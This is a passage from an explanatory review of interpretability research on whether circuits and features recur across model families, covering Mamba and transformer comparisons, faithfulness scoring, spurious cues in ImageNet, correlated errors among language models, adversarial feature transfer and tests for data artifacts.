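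Xu also reports that GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification, preferring the correct name on only 57% of prompts. This is odd because researchers first described the circuit for this task in that model. Xu chose names that are single tokens in the three larger models' tokenizers, and GPT-2's tokenizer may split some of them.

Each model in the comparison comes from a single training run. Xu points out that the most important head type might also differ between seeds, in which case these differences would have little to do with model families.

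### From transformers to Mamba

Mamba is a language model architecture without attention heads. Each layer uses a short convolution to blend a token with the few tokens before it, then updates a running state that carries information forward through the text. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M. Both models were trained on the same text collection with the same tokenizer.

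The team trained SAEs on every layer of the Pythia and Mamba models and recorded the latents' activity on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they took its highest correlation with any Mamba latent, and these averaged 0.681. The average was 0.725 between Pythia and a copy retrained with a different seed, and 0.806 between two sets of SAEs trained on one Pythia model. Random latents with the same sparsity almost never averaged more than 0.196. On a scale where 0.196 is zero and 0.806 is one, the retrained Pythia scores 0.87 and Mamba 0.80, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did.

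The comparison slightly favours Mamba, whose 24 layers offer twice as many candidate latents as Pythia's 12. A more important weakness is that random latents do not control for the shared tokens, whereas SAEs trained on an untrained network would. The best-matched latents, with correlations close to 1, were mostly for single tokens, while latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The study is good evidence that the two architectures share simple features when the data and tokenizer are the same, and weaker evidence that they share abstract ones.

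Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba by patching in activations from a text in which a different token followed the first occurrence of the repeated token. Patching the running state in layer 17 had the largest effect. In the Okafor text, the convolution would merge "Ada" with "Okafor" and write the pair into that state one token late, at the word after "Okafor", a delay that transformers don't have. At the second "Ada", the model would then retrieve the pair. They describe the Mamba and transformer circuits as the same algorithm, in which the model joins each token to the one before it, stores the pair and looks it up later.

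Mamba's architecture partly forces this agreement. Mamba cannot directly access earlier text, so it has to store the pair as it processes it. A transformer could instead find the earlier "Ada" and then attend to the next position. That transformers join the two tokens in advance is therefore much more informative than that Mamba does. The comparison meets the intervention standard only for this coarse description, and Wang and colleagues made it by inspection and did not measure how similar the circuits are.

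### Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six answered at least 98% correctly. The researchers swapped the two numbers to get a prompt with the opposite answer. They then patched each head's output from one run into the other and measured how much of the logit difference this restored.

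They also plotted the residual stream along its two main directions to see whether prompts with the answer "Yes" were already separate from those with the answer "No" before the strongest head acted.

| Model | Share restored by strongest head | Share restored by next head | Answers visibly separate beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | no |
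| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | no |
| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | yes |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | yes |

In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 sends information to the two strongest heads, both in layer 24. One of these contributes most to a neuron that favours "Yes", and the other to a neuron that favours "No". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar branching structure. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit with a few decisive heads, whereas Llama and Gemma compute the answer earlier and spread the computation over many heads.

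The evidence for this contrast is mixed. In the patching results, Llama's computation looks more concentrated than Qwen2.5-7B's, since its strongest head restores 2.6 times as much as the next one, compared with 1.7 times in the Qwen model. The evidence for a different mechanism in Llama therefore comes only from the plots, and a plot of two directions cannot show an answer encoded in a third. A linear classifier trained on the whole residual stream would be a better test.

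Tokenization may also contribute. Judging by the positions the researchers patched, Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit number into two tokens, while the other models use one token per digit. Llama could decide most comparisons in one step by using the first token, which contains several digits. This might explain why Llama's answer appears early, but it wouldn't explain why Gemma's does, since Gemma reads one digit at a time.

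The agreement within Qwen is also less complete than the summary suggests. The strongest connection between two heads restored 0.40 of the difference in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B, the traced connections involve head 6 of layer 22, although patching had identified head 5. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma because they found no clear heads to start from, so the study does not compare complete circuits across families.

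### Different circuits for one task in one model

Circuits from two models can also differ because the researchers used different prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. One variant of indirect object identification has three people instead of two. They tested within each of three models whether the circuit from one variant also worked on another.

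Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither. The gaps in faithfulness could be large. For example, one task lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

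One-way transfer does not necessarily mean that the mechanisms are separate, since the circuit for a harder variant of a task may contain the whole circuit for an easier one. Some transfer failures may also come from the discovery method. Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in the test prompts, but repeating discovery on one model can produce considerably different circuits for the same task.

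The results varied by task. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, the standard test for induction circuits, transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 pairs for indirect object identification did. Induction circuits have also replicated better across architectures. If indirect object identification has no single circuit within one model, it is not surprising that studies of different models disagree about it.

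Rai and colleagues also found that a single faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Most of its connections were also in at least one of the single-task circuits.

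A team that pools several kinds of prompt could find similar circuits in two models that use different mechanisms for each kind. A comparison between families should use the same prompts for every model and analyse each kind separately. It should also report how well circuits transfer between kinds within one model, because a drop in transfer between models is weak evidence that they differ if the drop within one model is just as large.

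### How the choice of score decides the verdict

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same circuits by scoring them differently. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs the same analysis on many models. They applied one discovery method to six model families on two tasks, indirect object identification and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

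They calculated faithfulness as

F = (m_circuit − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt),

where m is the score on the task, for example the logit difference. The terms m_clean and m_corrupt come from running the full model on the original prompt and on one that calls for a different answer. To get m_circuit, the researchers run the original prompt and interfere with everything outside the circuit. In the patching version, they give the outside components their activations from the other prompt. In the ablation version, they set the outputs of those components to zero.

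| Model | Names, patching | Names, ablation | Years, patching | Years, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

With a threshold of 0.8, all twelve circuits pass under patching, but only five pass under ablation. A paper using patching could report a faithful circuit in every family, while one using ablation could report that the method fails on names in five of the six families.

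Both prompts need much of the same processing, such as recognising that a name should come next. Patching leaves this processing in place and tests whether the circuit carries the information that distinguishes the prompts, while ablation removes it and tests whether the circuit can do the task alone. Patching is the more relevant test for a claim about how models choose between "John" and "Mary", because a low ablation score may only mean that the circuit depends on general processing outside it.

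The patching scores are still less impressive than they look, because these circuits are very large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit for names kept 371 of the 528 attention heads and MLP blocks. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for names did only 1.2 times as well as an equally large random selection of components. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, limited their circuits to 5% of a model's connections.

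A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that two circuits are alike, because Seth and colleagues searched for a new circuit in each model and scored it only in that model. In the extreme case, counting each whole model as its own circuit would give a faithfulness of 1 in every family.

Even within GPT-2 small, two discovery methods found circuits with high patching scores but very different top-ranked components. The method behind the table ranked 9 of 15 heads from the published name circuit among its top 15 components. Another method's circuit scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under ablation, but its top 15 components included 12 MLP blocks and none of the published heads. Because the circuits keep most of the model, the published heads may still appear lower in the second ranking. Someone who compared only the top components would have reported a complete failure to replicate.

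### Training one dictionary on two models

Most of these studies analyse each model separately and then compare the results. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues instead analysed pairs of large vision models with a shared set of latents. They extended cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use their latents to predict what later layers compute, so that one set of latents covers many layers of both models. They call the resulting circuits universal circuits.

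For each class of image, such as rabbits, they found a circuit in each model and kept the latents that appeared in both. These shared latents, usually a few hundred per pair of models, were enough to recover 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other latents appeared in only one model's circuit, even though they were available to both.

Joint training can make different features look shared. Suppose one feature in the first model and a different feature in the second are active on 95% of the same images. The training objective rewards sparsity, so the loss can be lower with one latent that writes a different direction in each model than with two latents, even though using one causes a small error on the remaining images. The analyst would then count two features as one shared feature.

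The pneumonia networks could have this problem. If one network relied on the portable machine's mark and another on signs of disease, a joint latent could represent the mark in the first and the disease in the second. The shared circuit would reproduce both networks' answers on the hospital's archive. Only X-rays with the mark or the disease, but not both, would reveal the difference.

Joint methods can also exaggerate differences. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, often to find features that only one of them has. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder can separate two features for the same concept because each responds most strongly to different examples. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore recommends the method as a first step, followed by rigorous validation with other methods.

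In one result that goes beyond reconstruction, Thasarathan and colleagues transferred a class from one vision model to another without gradient training in the receiving model. This is better evidence of a shared computation than the accuracy figures, because the second model's later layers had to use what the researchers inserted. The evidence would be stronger still if they had trained the joint latents without images of that class.

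One could check for bias directly by training joint latents on two networks known to rely on different cues, such as the colour and digit classifiers from the stitching experiments. If training produced a large shared circuit for that pair, a similar result for two ordinary vision models would be weak evidence that they work alike.

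## Agreement that comes from shared training data

Models from different developers often learn from much the same data, so a feature or circuit can recur across model families only because of quirks in that data. Image classifiers are the clearest example, because many of them train on the same public dataset, ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How a bird feeder becomes evidence for a hummingbird

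One of these classes is "hummingbird". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found that a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the class's training images and partly visible in another 15%. Hummingbird feeders appear in no other class.

Even if feeders also appear in 0.01% of the other photographs, seeing one multiplies the odds of "hummingbird" by 0.15/0.0001 = 1,500. With 1,000 equally common classes, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 3:2 before the network has used any sign of a bird. Every network trained on these photographs can reduce its loss by using this correlation, whatever its architecture or seed.

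Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder feature by splitting a network's score for each class into contributions from separate directions in its last hidden layer:

score for class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

One contribution to the hummingbird score was largest for images with feeders. When the researchers altered a plain grey image to increase this contribution, a feeder appeared but no bird. They found 322 contributions of this kind in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

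They then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different networks all classified as "hummingbird". Some showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also a class. The networks agree partly because the researchers kept only photographs that all four misclassified. Networks that were not used to select the photographs provide a better test. For 100 of the cues, the team collected 75 photographs that show the cue without the object, and measured how often a network assigns the class a higher probability for a genuine picture of the object than for one of these photographs. A network that did not rely on the cues should score 100%. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k scored 85%.

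Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, studied another accidental feature of the same collection, the Chinese watermarks on some training photographs, notably in the class "carton". They pasted random Chinese characters into 998 photographs and measured how well each class score separated the marked photographs from the originals. In nearly all of the 20 networks, some class scores were sensitive to the characters, including those for "carton", "monitor" and "broom". Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had weaker effects, mainly on classes where one would expect text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", so the networks were unlikely to be responding simply to writing of any kind.

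### Why the feature is real but the task claim is false

The feeder feature affects the network's output. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive part of the 322 contributions from the first network's scores, its result on the cue-only photographs rose from 63% to 76%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

To do the same in other networks, they looked for the direction whose activity most closely tracked each original contribution. Removing these directions raised the vision transformer's score only from 85.0% to 85.9%. The search always returns some direction, so this is weak evidence that the transformer has a matching component. The evidence that the transformer relies on the same cues is much stronger.

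Two of the three kinds of claim are therefore true here. In the first network, one direction detects feeders and raises the hummingbird score. Across the model class, networks trained on ImageNet-1k tend to treat feeders as evidence for hummingbirds. The third claim, that this direction captures what makes something a picture of a hummingbird, is false, since an empty feeder can activate it.

Finding the feature in another ImageNet network supports the model-class claim. It is almost no evidence for the task claim, because the network would probably have learned the feature whether or not that claim is true, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

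A shortcut can reflect a real association. Feeders do attract hummingbirds, and people also use context to recognise things. The task claim fails because the association is much stronger in the training set than in the world.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Outside researchers can't search the training data of most commercial language models for misleading patterns that several models may have learned. But they can check whether the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

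| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Kim and colleagues used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on Helm. Having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data, the only dataset with that information. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm. Choosing the best model from each of several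 companies is therefore a poor way to get independent errors.

The random baseline makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose that, of the models that get a question wrong, 70% choose one option and 15% choose each of two others. Two of these models choosing independently will then agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm. Models may favor a wrong option because a misconception is common in the training text, but also because the question is badly worded.

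Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain why more accurate models share more of their errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same error, and such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability for "yes" minus the outcome, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some outcomes may have been in the training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation hardly changed, going from 0.77 to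 0.78.

These correlations are weaker evidence of shared bias than they appear, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters give completely unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the errors correlate at

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86,

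even though the forecasters have nothing in common. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that resolved "yes" and questions that resolved "no" would avoid this problem.

Spiro suggests that overlapping web data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures may all contribute to the correlation, but does not separate their effects. The models' average bias on each of five topics also correlated at 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT, which is consistent with the models learning these biases from human writing. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics.

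Both studies are about outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about internals. Two models can reach the same wrong answer through different circuits. Still, shared mistakes are a reason to doubt that the models provide independent evidence about the world. This doubt matters most for task claims.

### Fragile features that many networks learn

Researchers can separate the effect of data from other causes more directly by changing the data. One early case comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. An image altered to fool one network often fools others with different architectures.

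Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that independently trained networks learn the same fragile features from the data. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over inputs x is clearly positive. A useful feature is fragile if small, well-chosen changes to the inputs can destroy its correlation with the label.

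To test this, they altered each training photograph until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, where chance accuracy is 10%, the new network was 63.3% accurate when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% accurate when all images from a given class received the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see in them predicted the wrong label.

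The new network must have learned from patterns that people don't notice and that also occur in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. This supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer because the networks learn the same fragile features.

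*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) complicates this explanation. The researchers extracted fragile features from ordinary classifiers and used them to train networks with other objectives, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. On a 200-class dataset, a classifier trained on these features kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with natural images, but a network trained to match altered versions of the same image kept only 7.4%. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between objectives. The researchers conclude that the features are shortcuts specific to one type of training. The features came from classifiers, though, so other objectives may have fragile features of their own.

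*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the division between them may be less sharp than the experiments suggest. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures and found that changing the architecture affected how well attacks transferred between networks more than changing the initialisation or training settings did. Transfer is therefore evidence that networks have something in common, but not that the similarity comes from the data alone.

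### Separating data from objective and architecture

Networks that use different cues can look alike if those cues usually occur together, as fur texture and dog bodies do. In the blog post *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones gives the example of one network that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails.

*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) used rebuilt images to separate cues such as a cat's ears and tail. These images are much like the artificial ones in the stricter stitching test, but they start from another photograph instead of noise. If a network that relies on tails is used to rebuild a cat from a photograph of a toucan, the toucan gets a cat's tail but no cat's ears, so a network that relies on ears will not respond to it as a cat. Nine ImageNet architectures had an average CKA of 0.67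 on ordinary photographs and much lower scores on rebuilt ones.

Rebuilt images can show whether two networks use the same cue, but not whether the cue is part of the task. If both networks rely on feeders to identify hummingbirds, both will classify a toucan with a feeder added as a hummingbird, and the comparison will correctly count the networks as similar.

Jones and colleagues also found that networks were more alike the harder they were to fool with adversarial examples, and suggested that studying one such robust network could reveal something about all of them. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) confirmed the trend for representations on ImageNet-1k with four similarity measures. On ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed it. The networks' predictions on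 ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. On rebuilt images, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets. The original finding therefore extends partly beyond ImageNet-1k, but a study of that dataset alone could not have established how far.

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets*, tested whether models that represent one set of images similarly also represent other sets similarly. They calculated CKA, a measure of representational similarity, for all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then correlated the pairs' scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.76. It was highest for models trained without labels, and lowest when one model in each pair had learned from class labels and the other from captions. Architecture had little effect on the correlation.

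The effect of training data is harder to judge from this comparison because objective and data vary together. For example, only models trained on captions had learned from the largest collections. In a smaller test, Ciernik and colleagues kept the objective fixed and compared four architectures trained on ImageNet-1k with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. The similarities between Places365 models were more consistent across datasets. The researchers suggest that narrow training data leaves fewer possible solutions, so the models may converge on a specialised solution rather than a general picture of reality. Four models form only six pairs, so each of these correlations uses very few points.

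Shared data can also make models differ. On ImageNet-1k, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity, which Ciernik and colleagues attribute to the many contextual cues in the dataset's photographs. Two networks can succeed by relying on different shortcuts, so disagreement between them doesn't show that either has avoided shortcuts.

### Overlapping corpora and distillation

Language models from different developers can be related through their data because they train on overlapping web text. Text written by one company's model can also appear on the web and become training data for another company's model.

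The closest link is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, but a competitor can distill them too. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

A distilled model can pick up its teacher's mistakes, including ones that appear nowhere in human writing. Its internals may not match the teacher's, however. The students that imitated a bird classifier's answers, for example, lost most of the information about crest colour. A circuit shared by a teacher and its student is some evidence about how such models solve the task, but the two models should not count as separate sources of evidence about the world.

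Analysts often can't tell which models are related. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to all but about four of the 3,100 questions both got wrong (99.87%). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Overlapping web text is unlikely to explain this by itself, since the average pair of models agreed on only 60% of such questions. Before treating models as independent, a team could check whether they agree this closely on the questions they both get wrong.

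### Tests for a data artifact

If a shortcut and the real signs always occur together in the training data, no number of networks trained on it can show which of them matters for the task. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) puts the point more generally: two causal accounts can produce identical training data and still disagree about which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. Researchers therefore need different data, or outside knowledge of what might be a shortcut. For the pneumonia networks, the two explanations predict different results:

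| Test | If the feature tracks the portable machine's mark | If it tracks signs of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on another hospital's X-rays, which have no such marks | it does not appear | it appears again |
| Retrain on the same X-rays with the marks removed | it does not appear | it appears again |
| Add the mark to a healthy patient's X-ray | it becomes active | it stays inactive |
| Remove the mark from a sick patient's X-ray | it becomes inactive | it stays active |

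The first test needs two datasets from different sources, because a random split of one archive would leave the mark in both halves. Even different sources may have a common origin. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ignore many of the same changes to an image, especially in early layers. Both datasets come from one larger collection of small web photographs, so this agreement could reflect how that collection was made.

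Data from a second hospital may also contain its own shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a real pneumonia detector that worked badly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

Adding more varied data helps, but it may not remove a shortcut. ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, has a separate class for bird feeders, so a feeder should no longer count as evidence for a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k scored 92% on the cue-only photographs, compared with 85% for the one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Cues for some other classes, such as flags for "flagpole", still had a strong effect.

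The Okafor team could also use altered training data. Heads that copy earlier text help predict repeated names, but they also help predict the duplicated passages common in web text, such as licence notices. To test a claim that the circuit reflects how texts use names, the team could train small models on text without duplicated passages and see whether the circuit still forms. Removing repeated names while keeping the duplicated passages would test whether the circuit forms because of those passages instead.

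Making a network rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another, as happened in earlier work described in *Peel, Don't Whack*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, cautions that avoiding the known shortcuts does not prove that a network uses meaningful features. If the retrained pneumonia networks still share a feature after the mark is removed, that feature could be another shortcut, such as the position of the patient's arms in portable X-rays.

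The last two tests in the table need controls but no retraining. Pasting a mark into an X-ray changes the image in other ways, so researchers should also paste in a different mark of the same size, as Bykov and colleagues did with other scripts. For the colour and digit classifiers from the stitching experiments, the equivalent control is to pair each digit with the wrong colour.

Passing these tests with data from several sources can support a task claim more strongly than adding networks from one source can. A 0.1 chance of an artifact in one hospital's data limits the Bayes factor to 10. If two hospitals each have that chance independently, the limit rises to 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100. If both hospitals use the same portable machine, with the same mark, the limit stays at 10.
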